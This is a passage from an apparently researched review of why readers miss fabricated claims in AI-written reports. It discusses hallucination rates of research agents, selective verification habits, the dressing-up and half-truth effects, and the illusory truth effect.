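The rates are high because the questions were deliberately difficult, and newer models have replaced both of those tested. Some of the unsupported content also arose because the models could not open PDF files. The ratio of unsupported content to bad references is more informative than either rate. It was two to three without search, but four for Claude and eight for GPT-5.2 with search. Web search removed most of the errors that a quick check would have exposed but left many that take reading the sources to find. A reader who only confirms that references exist will therefore see a big improvement and may overestimate how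 much the rest of the text has improved.

A quick check of a reference can mislead. Linardon and colleagues found that 64% of the DOIs (permanent web links for publications) that GPT-4o attached to fabricated citations led to real papers on unrelated subjects. Someone who checked only that the link worked would have accepted the citation.

A claim can also be wrong even though its number appears in the source. *NumTrace* (2026) evaluates AI agents that answer questions from companies' financial filings. Every agent gave the right value for at least 91.6% of the scored claims in each type of filing. But on the quarterly reports in which large investors list their holdings, only 65% to 83% of claims also tied the number to the right thing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that 47 of 53 unsupported numbers in papers written by AI research agents were real values in the wrong place. A reader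 who searches the source for such a number will find it and may stop checking.

How an AI system produces a sentence also affects the sentence's reliability. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source deep research systems, in which several agents search, take notes and write the final report. In one of them, MS-Agent, the agent that summarised one web page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of the sentences sampled. The agent that wrote chapters from many notes made mistakes in 61.6%, although it ran on a larger model. In another system, AI-Q, passages copied from a single page had a 3.8% mistake rate, compared with 62.0% for summaries that combined all the pages from a search.

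These rates cover missing and incomplete citations as well as hallucinations, and the automated judge matched human labels on only 76% of a test sample. The contrast is still too large to dismiss. Sentences that restate one page are fairly safe, but a sentence that combines five is riskier, and checking it may mean reading all five pages instead of opening one.

Even so, claims that are easy to check can still be false. Min and colleagues sorted 30 of PerplexityAI's errors by type, and a third involved a wrong word, number, date or name that a single sentence of Wikipedia contradicted, such as "Pitcher of the Year" for "Pitcher of the Week". Anyone who happens to check the right detail can easily find errors like these.

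### How readers choose

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how they use ChatGPT and similar tools. Of those who used them, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they verify it selectively and 11% said they never do.

The selective checkers said they check when a mistake would have serious consequences, for instance in a university essay, or when they see a high risk of error. They also consider their experience with the tool and their knowledge of the subject. Some rely on instinct, like the participant who wrote, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct". Many skip simple facts, general knowledge and anything of no personal importance.

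Most of these reasons are sensible. Checking the claims that matter most limits the damage from errors, even if those claims are no more likely to be false than others. Skipping general knowledge also makes sense, because models are good at it, and people who check what they can't judge from their own knowledge should end up with more obscure subjects. Instinct is less reliable, because a fabrication usually reads like the accurate claims around it.

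But the 38% figure is probably too high, because people may not do what they report. Some participants who said they always verify also said they accept AI summaries unchecked. Ryser and colleagues also cite a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content.

For the first part of *U-Lens*, a project to design a tool for handling doubtful AI text, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people decide which claims to question. The participants used language models daily and had an average age of 23. Each read three texts by a small model, Qwen3-8B: a biography, an account of a historical event and a scientific explanation. The team picked subjects that people in a pilot group recognised but didn't know in detail. Participants highlighted anything that seemed doubtful while thinking aloud, and explained what they would do about it.

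Readers were often suspicious of very specific details, especially exact dates, numbers, names and titles, and also of vague wording, densely packed facts and contradictions. One reader asked how something could have been observed in 1054 and first detected in 1968. Readers who knew something about a subject noticed claims that conflicted with what they knew. Those who did not often felt a general doubt that they could not tie to any particular claim. One wanted to verify a whole paragraph for this reason, and some could not tell whether they had doubts at all.

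How they planned to handle a doubt depended on the effort involved. They would usually search the web for a suspicious date or name, because that was quick. If a passage was vague, they preferred to ask the model to explain it, which may only produce more text from the same source. They rarely planned to check a doubtful passage claim by claim, and instead considered asking for a new version, comparing another model's answer or giving up on the passage. They often let a doubt go if it seemed unimportant or hard to resolve.

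Suspicion of precise details would help readers catch a wrong date, but it would help less with a real number attached to the wrong experiment, because a quick search would seem to confirm the number. On unfamiliar subjects, where models are least reliable, readers were doubtful enough but had no particular claim to check. The study involved only 12 people, and the researchers had asked them to look for problems, so ordinary readers probably notice less.

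### How often the checks land on errors

Biswas and Lin's *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) is the largest study of ordinary use, covering 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's reply. It examines which features of an answer were associated with the user accepting, checking or challenging it. About 32% of the answers analysed attributed information to a source, but only 1.33% included a web address, so users rarely had a link to follow. Expressions of uncertainty in an answer slightly favoured checking over challenging. However, the analysis covers whole answers rather than individual claims, and conversation logs don't record searches that users made in other windows.

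In the experiment behind *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants answered questions with a language model's help and could open links or search the web. Their checking varied with how the screen displayed the model's uncertainty. When it showed uncertainty for the answer as a whole, they did less outside checking of correct answers than of incorrect ones. Displaying uncertainty can therefore direct people's checking towards incorrect answers, at least at the level of whole answers.

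None of these studies shows how often the claims people choose to check in ordinary use are false. Measuring this would require a record of every claim a reader checked, including checks made in other windows, and a reliable verdict on every claim in the text, including those the reader skipped. The survey has neither, and the formative study for *U-Lens* recorded why readers doubted a passage but not whether it was false. Mei and colleagues' later experiment did count how many times participants checked something that was wrong, but they had a fixed number of checks and used software that marked doubtful passages.

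It is also unclear how closely difficulty and error go together within a single report. The studies of rarity, position and type of detail each measure one feature, mostly in different models and tasks. In the 40-claim example, readers who choose their own five claims might therefore do much worse than the 24% that random checks achieve, or somewhat better.

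## Do true claims make a false neighbour more believable?

Readers judge an unchecked claim partly by the claims around it. Someone who doubts one sentence has usually just read several that seemed right, and these may soften the doubt. Propagandists have long counted on this. Ion Pacepa, a Romanian intelligence officer during the Cold War, wrote that a disinformation story needs a "kernel of truth" to succeed. When a language model fabricates two claims out of 40, the text has much the same structure, though nobody planned it.

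### The dressing-up experiments

In *Dressing-up disinformation*, Szegőfi, Stanciu and Heintz (2026) tested whether people believe an implausible claim more when accurate claims on the same topic accompany it. They call such a rise in belief the *dressing-up effect*. They ran three online experiments with 817 people, after publicly registering their plans. Szegőfi's doctoral thesis, *Gaming epistemic vigilance* (2025), describes the experiments in detail.

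The team wrote 12 short scenarios about art, health, biology and history, avoiding politics. Each had an implausible target claim and a set of accurate claims on the same subject. A preliminary group of 140 people rated each statement on its own, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 6 (completely accurate). The team kept the six scenarios in which the target averaged below 3 and the accurate claims averaged above 4.5.

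In the first experiment, participants read a whole scenario, then saw it again with the target claim underlined and rated only that claim. The average rating was 2.69 when the target appeared alone and 3.33 when accurate claims accompanied it. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the rise was 0.69 points, a little under half a standard deviation. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so the average reader went from thinking the claim fairly inaccurate to being nearly undecided. People often check a claim because they doubt it, so even a modest loss of doubt could matter.

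Three further comparisons ruled out simpler explanations:

- Longer messages might seem more expert. But when implausible claims of the same length accompanied the target, it averaged only 2.57.
- Accurate claims might have to come first, to put the reader in a trusting mood. But the target averaged 3.34 when they came after it.
- The accurate claims might have been arguments for the target. But they also raised ratings of the *opposite* of each target, by 0.83 points, and they can't have been good evidence for both.

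In the second experiment, one speaker made the accurate claims and another made the target claim. The target claim's average rating was 2.41, no higher than when it appeared alone, so the effect disappeared. The single-speaker ratings came from the first experiment, which makes this comparison weaker than one that assigns people at random. Still, the gap between one speaker and two was 0.93 points, larger than the original effect.

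The third experiment tested whether people were simply not trying. For each scenario, participants received 10 pence and could bet any part of it that the target was accurate, with a correct bet paying triple. They had 35 seconds, too little time to look up the answer. They bet on 64.5% of the targets that appeared alone and 70.1% of those with accurate claims. Money did not remove the effect, but a bet doesn't necessarily show that the participant believed the claim. Because a correct bet paid triple, betting was profitable on average if the claim had more than about one chance in three of being true, so a participant could sensibly bet on a claim they thought was probably false.

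### How trust passes from one claim to the next

Szegőfi and colleagues argue that the effect comes from careful reading, not gullibility. People judge a claim partly by how much they trust its source, and judge an unfamiliar source partly by whether its claims seem right. An accurate claim therefore raises trust in the source, which makes the source's next claim more believable. The explanation is *Bayesian*, meaning that people revise each belief according to how well it would have predicted what they just saw.

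In a simplified version of their model, a source is either knowledgeable and always labels claims correctly as true or false, or ignorant and labels them at random. Let t be the reader's trust, the probability that the source is knowledgeable. The source then calls a true claim true with probability (1 + t)/2, and a false one true with probability (1 − t)/2.

The reader begins with t = 50% and gives the target claim a 25% chance of being true. If the source asserts only the target, the reader's belief in it becomes

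(0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25) = 50%

Now suppose the source first asserts something that the reader is already 95% sure of. A knowledgeable source would do this with probability 0.95 and an ignorant one with probability 0.5. Trust rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or 66%. The source now has an 83% chance of asserting the target if it is true and a 17% chance if it is false, so belief in the target becomes

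(0.25 × 0.83) / (0.25 × 0.83 + 0.75 × 0.17) = 62%

The source's endorsement of the target accounts for the first 25 points of the rise. The accurate claim adds the last 12, though its only connection to the target is that both come from the same source.

| What accompanies the target | Trust in the target's source | Belief in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| One accurate claim | 66% | 62% |
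| Three accurate claims | 87% | 83% |
| Three accurate claims from an unconnected source | 50% | 50% |
| One claim as implausible as the target | 33% | 40% |

The model explains why a second speaker's accurate claims didn't help, since they aren't evidence about the first speaker. It also explains why order made no difference, since a reader who has seen all the claims can combine the evidence in any order and reach the same answer.

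This explanation fits the implausible companions less well. It predicts a clear fall in belief (last row of the table), but in the experiment implausible claims lowered the average rating only from 2.69 to 2.57. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data favoured no difference by a factor of about six. Accurate companions raised belief in the target, but there is little sign that implausible ones lowered it. *Dressing-up disinformation* raises the possibility that people follow a "rule of least resistance" and change their beliefs as little as they can. This might let them disregard a dubious companion without thinking worse of the speaker. The experiments didn't test this or measure how much participants trusted the source, so the only evidence for the whole explanation is the pattern of ratings.

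Assuming that a source is all-or-nothing also exaggerates how fast trust grows. In the team's simulations, a source can know anything from none to all of the claims on a subject, and the reader estimates the share. A reader who initially considers every share equally likely, and then hears three accurate claims they are sure of, should raise their belief in the target from 50% to 61%, not to 83%.

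In the simulations in *Dressing-up disinformation*, accurate claims do most to make a false one believable when the audience is unsure about the source. The simple model shows the same pattern. A reader who begins with 95% trust in the source already gives the false claim a 93% chance of being true, and three accurate claims add only 6 points, compared with 33 for a reader who begins at 50%. A false claim that seems nearly impossible to the reader gains little in absolute terms. If the reader initially gives it a 1% chance, the source's word and three accurate claims together raise that to 13%.

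The speakers in these experiments were anonymous, and the other experiments in this section used social media posts, news articles or short texts that were not presented as AI output. Applying the results to AI text is therefore an inference. If the model is right, people who use a chatbot every day should be less affected, because they already have a settled opinion of it. Someone trying an unfamiliar research agent would be more affected, because its first accurate paragraphs are most of what they know about it. Warnings about hallucinations might make readers warier of AI than of an anonymous speaker, or the effect of the warnings might fade as one paragraph after another turns out to be right.

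People can also trust a claim because of the source named. Vaccari and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* that a credible source helps accurate news spread on messaging services such as WhatsApp, but that deceivers can also exploit its credibility.

### When this inference goes wrong

One correct claim is a good reason to trust another when the same thing makes both correct. A historian who gives the correct date for an obscure treaty has probably read about it, and so is more likely to be right about its terms. A reader can then use the claims they can judge as evidence about the ones they can't.

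The inference fails when a source's accuracy on easy claims is unrelated to its accuracy on hard ones. Suppose an AI system always gets well-known facts right but has only a 50% chance of knowing an obscure detail. It will get three well-known claims right whether or not it knows the detail, so those claims should leave the reader's belief in the detail at 50%. A reader who treats the system as a single source, either knowledgeable or not, will reach 83%. The real case is probably less extreme, since a model that knows the basics of a subject may well know more of its details. But as the previous section described, models are much less reliable on rare facts than on popular ones, and readers are best able to recognise the popular ones.

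It also fails for the scattered errors described earlier, because one correct claim is no evidence about the next if the reader already knows the source's error rate.

Participants in the dressing-up experiments only recognised the accurate claims as plausible. Someone who spot-checks a report confirms them, which ought to raise trust even more. In the simple model, an ignorant source would label five claims correctly only one time in 32, so five clean checks raise a reader's trust in the source from 50% to 97%. If the source then asserts a claim that the reader had given a 25% chance, their belief in it rises to 96%. But if the source is a 40-claim report with two fabrications, five clean checks leave both fabrications among the other 35 claims, and the chance that any one of these is false rises slightly, from 5.0% to 5.7%. None of the experiments here measured trust after a clean spot-check,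 so how much real readers' trust would rise is unknown.

### Does the order of true and false statements matter?

An earlier pair of experiments seems to contradict the finding that order makes no difference. In *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, Barchetti, Neybert and colleagues (2022) joined pairs of statements with "therefore" to make social media posts. One post began with the true premise that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses and ended with the false conclusion that sustainability means putting the environment above people. Another reversed the two statements. Participants rated how truthful and how honest the post was on a seven-point scale.

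The first experiment had 287 participants and covered sustainability. The second had 425, covered genetically modified crops, and also measured "bullshit receptivity", the tendency to find depth in sentences that are grammatical but meaningless, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". The table gives the average ratings.

| Post | Sustainability | Modified crops, low receptivity | Modified crops, medium | Modified crops, high |
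|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, therefore true | 5.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| True, therefore false | 5.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| False, therefore true | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| False, therefore false | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Barchetti and colleagues call this the *half-truth effect*: a message seems truer when it opens with a true statement, even if a false one follows. In the sustainability experiment, a post with a true opening and a false conclusion scored 0.9 points higher than one with the same two statements in reverse. It did not score significantly lower than a post with no false statement. The differences between the four kinds of post accounted for about 10% of the variation in ratings.

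In the second experiment, only people with low receptivity showed the effect when they first read the posts. The others rated all four kinds of post about equally. Barchetti and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who assess the opening statement stick with their verdict, while people who respond mainly to how a sentence sounds don't assess it. The result is consistent with Szegőfi's view that true statements can mislead people only if they are at least somewhat vigilant.

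The two teams measured different things. Szegőfi's participants rated only the target claim, after reading the whole scenario twice. Barchetti's participants rated the entire post, so their ratings partly reflected the true statement. Barchetti's team also had no group that saw the false statement alone, so their experiments can't show whether a true opening made the false statement more believable. The word "therefore" also turns the first statement into a premise. A false premise undermines an argument in a way that a false conclusion may not, at least for a reader who doesn't check whether the conclusion follows.

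The results are therefore compatible. Order probably matters little when readers go back to judge one claim in a passage, and more when they form an overall impression of an argument. Readers of AI reports usually do the latter. Models also often put their most reliable facts first, which is the order more likely to make a later false claim believable.

Corrections didn't remove the half-truth effect. Participants saw their post again with a correction attached, and later re-rated the original. In the sustainability experiment, ratings fell for all four kinds of post, but posts with a true opening and a false conclusion still scored 4.6, compared with 3.7 for posts with a false opening and a true conclusion.

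### Partly false stories and supporting details

Statements in real texts are rarely separable, and two experiments used texts closer to ordinary reading. In July 2020, researchers showed 1,490 people in Germany news articles about the arrival of refugees in Mannheim during the pandemic and the risk of catching COVID-19 from runners. Each article had an accurate, a partly false and a wholly fabricated version. The accurate article on refugees said they had followed the distancing rules. The partly false version also described their arrival but said they stood too close together, and the fabricated one said they held illegal parties.

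Participants rated credibility on a seven-point scale. In a statistical model that allowed for prior attitudes, the partly false article on refugees scored about 0.5 points lower than the accurate one, and the fabricated article scored about 1.6 points lower. For the articles on runners, the differences were about 1.1 and 1.8. Stories closer to the truth were more credible, but the experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the accurate material, because the fabricated stories were also more extreme. An illegal party is harder to believe than a crowded bus stop, regardless of the surrounding text.

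A fact-check convinced readers that both the partly false and the fabricated articles were inaccurate. But it reduced their agreement with an article's position, such as keeping a greater distance from runners, only if the article had been wholly fabricated. Readers of a partly false article may have assumed, not unreasonably, that the rest of it still supported its message.

van Moort and Rapp (2026), in *Supportively beneficial or convincingly problematic?*, looked at the sentences that lead up to a claim. Their 82 Dutch-speaking participants judged whether statements about well-known historical topics were true, and the next day read 32 short texts containing true or false versions of them. One or two sentences before each version either supported it or called it into question. After supporting sentences, people made more mistakes about false statements than they had the day before, and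 fewer about true ones. After sentences that called the statement into question, their accuracy did not change. It made no difference whether the text looked like a tweet or plain prose.

The supporting sentences in this study gave reasons or background for the claim, whereas Szegőfi's accurate claims deliberately gave none. AI text generally contains both kinds of material, as when a fabricated study has a plausible method and sample size and appears in a paragraph whose other studies are real. Their effects might add up, but neither experiment combined them. Van Moort and Rapp also used events that participants could be expected to know about, whereas readers of a specialist report have less knowledge to check the supporting detail against.

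### What a run of similar claims does to the next one

Implausible neighbours can also make a false claim more believable, at least when they come from many sources. Scientific American's *How Blatantly False Headlines Can Distort What We Believe In* describes five experiments by Reed Orchinik of MIT and his colleagues, with nearly 5,500 participants. Those who saw streams of headlines in which 58% to 80% were implausible or false found milder, unrelated headlines more believable than other participants did. This happened whether they had rated the earlier headlines or only read them.

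In an undergraduate thesis, *Misinformation Across Generations*, Da Silva (2025) showed 189 people many or few implausible headlines and found no effect on their belief in other headlines. A study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

The contrast with the dressing-up experiments is smaller than it looks. Szegőfi's implausible claims left belief in the target claim about unchanged, and belief was lower only when compared with the effect of adding accurate claims. The implausible claims also came from the same speaker and concerned the same topic as the target, so they gave readers a reason to distrust the speaker. Orchinik's headlines were unrelated stories with no common author. Implausible claims from a single source might make its milder claims seem reasonable by comparison but also damage its credibility, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. This is a guess, since neither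 team set out to separate them.

Blatant absurdities are uncommon in the output of current models, so experiments with mostly true material are a better guide to mixed outputs. In *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, Orchinik (2024) gave people news feeds that were either largely true or largely false. People made more and faster errors on whichever kind of headline was rarer, so those who had seen many true headlines were more likely to mistake a false one for true. A preprint of this work, *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, reports the same pattern in a second experiment that rewarded participants for their answers. In its computational model, people's first reactions behaved like Bayesian priors, or starting estimates, of how likely a headline was to be true, and these persisted for a while after the mixture changed.

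*From Truth-Oriented to False-Oriented Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which 499 people judged health and science information. Those who read several false items in a row became more likely to judge the next item false, and their judgements also became more accurate. The absurd headlines had the opposite effect. The results may differ because extreme absurdity changes a reader's standard of comparison, while ordinary falsehoods lead the reader to expect more of them.

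Readers can expect the next claim to be true because most earlier ones were, without trusting any particular source. This habit works well overall, since someone who accepts every claim in a text that is 95% accurate will be right 95% of the time, but it fails on the few false claims. Suppose a sentence seems slightly off to the reader, and false claims give this impression three times as often as true ones. If half the claims in the text are false, the impression should lower the reader's confidence in the sentence from 50% to 25%, and they would probably reject it or look it up. If the text is 95% accurate, the same impression should lower their confidence only from 95% to 86%, and they would probably read on.

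## Does familiarity make an invented detail feel true?

People tend to judge statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. A reader who lets a slightly odd sentence pass will often meet it again, in the report's conclusion or on a second reading, and it may then seem truer because it is familiar. Unlike trust in a source that was right before, this effect doesn't require the reader to have any opinion of the source.

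### The standard experiment

In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino published one of the first demonstrations that familiarity can make a statement feel true. As *That’s just like, your opinion, man* recounts, they asked people to judge the validity of true and false statements, including the false "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, the same people judged lists that mixed old statements with new ones. They rated the old statements as more valid, whether true or false.

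Most later experiments take a single session. Participants read a series of statements, often rating how interesting each one is, and then judge the truth of a longer list that mixes those statements with new ones. The effect is the difference between the truth ratings of repeated and new statements. Researchers usually pick obscure facts, such as where the world's largest lithium deposits are, so that participants know little about them.

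Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that repetition raised truth ratings by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a random rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a random rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition did nothing. The comparable estimate in a 2010 meta-analysis was 0.53 standard deviations. The new estimate corrects for publication bias, which was a concern because 96% of the studies in an earlier review had reported statistically significant results.

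In comparisons between studies, repetition increased the perceived truth of true and false statements about equally, and the proportion of true statements in the list made no difference. A fabrication surrounded by accurate claims should therefore gain about as much from repetition as one in a list that is half false. Paraphrases worked at least as well as exact repetitions, although only 16 of the 366 effect sizes involved them. A claim that appears in a report's summary and again, reworded, in the body may therefore gain credibility from repetition within a single reading. According to EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect*, perceived truth rises most at the second encounter, and further repetitions add little.

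### Does knowing better help?

Repetition can raise belief in a false statement even among people who know the correct answer, although researchers long assumed it couldn't. Fazio and colleagues found this effect in 2015 when they included false versions of facts that participants knew. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* reports a similar result from 668 people who rated false claims about commonly known facts.

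Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how people decide whether a statement is true. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and rely on how easy the statement feels to process only if they find nothing. In the ease-first model, they search their memory only if the statement does not feel easy to process. The ease-first model fitted the results better, which suggested that people accept some falsehoods because they never consult what they know.

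*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that conclusion. The original knowledge-first model assumed that people can refute a false statement as easily as they can confirm a true one. Refuting should be harder, because a false statement is less likely to remind the reader of the relevant fact, and the reader also has to notice the conflict. Once the researchers allowed for this, the two models fitted the older data about equally well.

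In one experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. In a second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. For the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, a relevant hint was "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not". Relevant hints made people much more accurate but did not change the size of the repetition effect. The knowledge-first model fitted the results of both experiments better, though its fit to the second was imperfect.

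Readers probably draw on what they know before they rely on familiarity, and this knowledge shrinks the effect of repetition without reliably removing it. Knowledge helps most against claims the reader would have rejected anyway. Repetition does more to make a plausible fabrication about an obscure trial feel true.

### Ease of reading or links in memory?

The older explanation of the effect is *processing fluency*, the ease with which people take in a statement. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. McLennan's master's thesis, *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims* (2023), describes other ways to produce the same mistake. People rate statements as truer when the text contrasts strongly with the background, and they find the rhyming "woes unite foes" truer than "woes unite enemies".

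Unkelbach and Rom (2017) proposed a different explanation in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*. They proposed that people judge a statement by whether the things it refers to have coherent links in memory. Someone who reads that the Nile flows northwards links what they know about the Nile with what they know about north. When they read the sentence again, the link already exists, so the statement seems true.

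Both explanations predict that repeated claims will seem truer, but they differ on claims that are only partly familiar. In McLennan's example, a person reads the true claim "the Nile River flows northwards" and later the false claim that the Nile is the longest river in Asia. If the effect comes from fluency, the familiar words "the Nile River" should make the false claim easier to process, and so somewhat more believable than a new one. If it comes from coherent links, the false claim should seem no more believable than a new one, because the reader has never connected the Nile with Asia.

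Fabrications in a mixed output nearly always have familiar parts, such as the name of a drug the report has already discussed, and there is some reason to expect these parts to mislead people. In one memory experiment that McLennan describes, people read a list containing "birdsong" and "blackmail", and 15 minutes later wrongly remembered having read "blackbird". Similarly, an invented reference often combines a real author, a real journal and the usual title words, so a reader may feel sure of having seen the paper before.

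### The test of partly familiar claims

McLennan ran three experiments on the question. Participants read 40 trivia claims and rated how interesting they were. They later judged whether each claim in a second list was true or false. Some of these claims were exact repetitions, some were new, and some joined a familiar half to a new half. McLennan had dropped any claim that nearly everyone in a preliminary study judged the same way.

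The table shows how much more often people judged familiar and partly familiar claims true than new ones, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Participants | Typical delay | Familiar claims | Partly familiar claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 292 | 10 minutes | +25 | −5 to −4 |
| 2 | 208 | Nearly 3 days | +15 | −2 to +3 |
| 3 | 208 | Over 2 days | +13 | Within 1 point |

People found the familiar claims more believable, as usual, but treated the partly familiar ones much like new ones. This is evidence against the idea that a familiar "kernel of truth" makes the rest of a claim believable.

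The later experiments addressed two objections. After only ten minutes, people might have remembered the original claim and rejected the altered one because it didn't match, so McLennan lengthened the delay. Fluency might also work only by contrast, so that a partly familiar claim feels easy next to new claims but not next to familiar ones. In the third experiment, one group saw partly familiar claims alongside familiar ones, and another saw them alongside new ones. Both groups judged about the same share of the partly familiar claims true.

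A small effect is still possible. If being half familiar gave a claim half the usual gain, the third experiment should have shown a rise of 6 or 7 points, which is only just within its margin of error. The first experiment makes a gain that large much less likely, but people could also remember the originals most easily in that experiment. In all three, half of the claims on the second list were partly familiar, and fluency may have more influence when fluent items are rare enough to stand out.

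The result also helps to explain the dressing-up effect. McLennan's partly familiar claims shared a subject with earlier claims but did not benefit, which suggests that a shared subject is not enough to produce the effect. His claims came from no particular speaker, so the contrast fits the view that accurate claims work by raising trust in whoever makes them.

### When familiar claims seem to lead to a false one

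Unkelbach and Rom's fourth experiment appears to contradict McLennan's. People were more likely to judge new statements true if these shared references with statements they had already seen. The results may differ because of how well the shared parts fit together. Udry and Barber, as summarised by Ye and colleagues, argue that repeated references raise belief only if their meaning stays consistent across statements. McLennan's claims repeated a subject or a predicate but gave readers no reason to connect it with the rest of the claim.

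In *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* (Zhou and Ding, 2025), participants saw several statements and later judged another that seemed to follow from them. They judged these inferred statements truer than new ones even when the inference was invalid. For example, if Ann is a friend of Ben and Ben is a friend of Carl, it doesn't follow that Ann is a friend of Carl, but a reader who has seen the first two statements may still find the third plausible.

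A fabrication that seems to follow from true claims seems more dangerous than one that merely mentions a familiar name. Suppose the report on the blood-pressure drug correctly states that the drug lowers blood pressure and, elsewhere, that high blood pressure causes strokes. A claim that the trial found fewer strokes would then seem to follow, although the trial never measured strokes. An invented approval date wouldn't follow from anything else in the report, and the drug's familiar name should do little to make the date more believable.

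A false claim can also be a slightly altered version of a true one. McLennan describes studies in which people read, for example, that most accidents at work occur on Mondays, then judged the claim that most occur on Fridays. Those who judged the altered claim immediately rated it less true than a new claim, presumably because they noticed the mismatch. In one of the studies, other participants waited a week and rated it more true than a new claim. Someone who has just read that the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points will probably notice if a report gives the figure as 18. A week later, the sentence about the drug may simply seem familiar, so looking up the figure again is safer than relying on having read the study.

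### Wrong words that fit

Readers can miss a false detail on first reading, even when they know the right answer. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" although they know that the Ark was Noah's, an error called the *Moses illusion*. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson, who told participants that some questions might be faulty. Participants still gave the mistaken answer 52.3% of the time across four faulty questions.

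The usual explanation is that readers don't work out the full meaning of every sentence. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* describes them as settling for a "good enough" interpretation, which produces an automatic answer. Moses is a biblical figure, so he fits the rough meaning of the question. In the same way, a heart-rate threshold of 175 instead of 170 fits a treatment guideline, and a real cardiologist's name fits an invented cardiology paper.

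Erickson and Mattson then turned the question into a statement that began with Moses's name, and asked whether it was true or false. Mistaken answers fell to 26.5%. People caught about half of the wrong names in the question and three-quarters in the statement, although they had the relevant knowledge and a warning. The catch rate of 0.6 assumed in the earlier calculations lies between these figures. The improvement suggests that checkers should check each name or number separately, but the experiment changed both the wording and the type of answer, so either could have helped.

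An error in an otherwise coherent story can also keep influencing readers after it has been corrected. In one set of studies that McLennan cites, people read about a house fire that started in flammable material left carelessly in a closet, then learned that the closet had been empty. The correction greatly weakened the false belief, but the closet story still influenced other judgements, such as whether an insurer could refuse to pay. A reader who finds a fabrication in a report may therefore need to recheck any conclusions they drew from it.

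### What weakens the illusory truth effect

Experimenters often tell participants at the start that some statements will be false, but AI reports rarely carry such a plain warning. Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, found that repeating a statement raised its truth ratings more than twice as much when participants had not been warned. The warning still made a difference three to six days later.

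Ye and colleagues did not find that a warning before the first reading reliably helped across the whole literature. The average effect was 0.34 with such a warning and 0.44 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. But nearly half of the effect sizes came from studies that didn't make clear whether participants had been warned, and those studies differed in many other ways. Jalbert and colleagues compared the two procedures directly, so their result is better evidence that an early warning helps. Ye and colleagues note that a warning just before the final judgement did not help in those experiments.

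Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) found in *Unveiling the truth* that telling people about the illusory truth effect and asking them to resist it also helps somewhat.

Judging accuracy during the first reading is more promising. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the average illusory-truth effect was 0.47 when people only read or listened to the statements at first, but 0.10 (not clearly different from zero) when they rated the truth of each statement the first time they saw it. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that the effect disappeared when people focused on accuracy, however much advertising they had seen.

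Ye and colleagues note that this protection seems to fade after about two days. It may also depend on knowledge. In an experiment by Brashier and colleagues, focusing on accuracy removed the effect of repetition only for false statements that participants knew enough to judge. For other false statements, the effect was as strong as it was in people who had not focused on accuracy.

Phrasing unfamiliar claims as questions may reduce how much repetition makes them seem true. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *“Questioning” the truth effect*, showed 100 people largely unknown facts either as statements or as questions, such as "Are the largest lithium deposits in the world located in Bolivia?" Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.87 standard deviations for statements and by 0.24 for questions, a rise that was not statistically significant. In two larger experiments, questions greatly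 reduced the effect but did not remove it. The reduction held even when people first read the claims as questions and later judged them as statements.

### Rereading an AI report

The most direct lesson for a checker is to judge claims on the first reading. Skimming the whole report before looking for errors makes every fabrication more familiar and so more believable, and this effect is strong when people read passively. Turning doubtful claims into questions while reading should also help, especially on an unfamiliar subject, and neither habit takes much time.

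The harm familiarity could do depends on how much of the text the checker examines. With the earlier catch rate of 0.6, someone who judges all 40 claims by reading alone misses both fabrications 16% of the time. If familiarity made them accept false claims 15 percentage points more often, as it did for claims in general in McLennan's second experiment, their catch rate would fall to 0.45 and they would miss both 30% of the time. For someone who examines only five random claims, the chance of missing both would rise only from 86% to 89%, because most of those misses happen when neither fabrication is among the five.

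These figures may overstate the problem. Some research has found a weaker effect when people see only repeated claims, with no new ones for comparison, as happens when someone rereads a report. The effect was also less than half as large for news headlines as for ordinary statements, possibly because the format of social media posts makes people more cautious. Readers who know that chatbots make things up might be similarly cautious.

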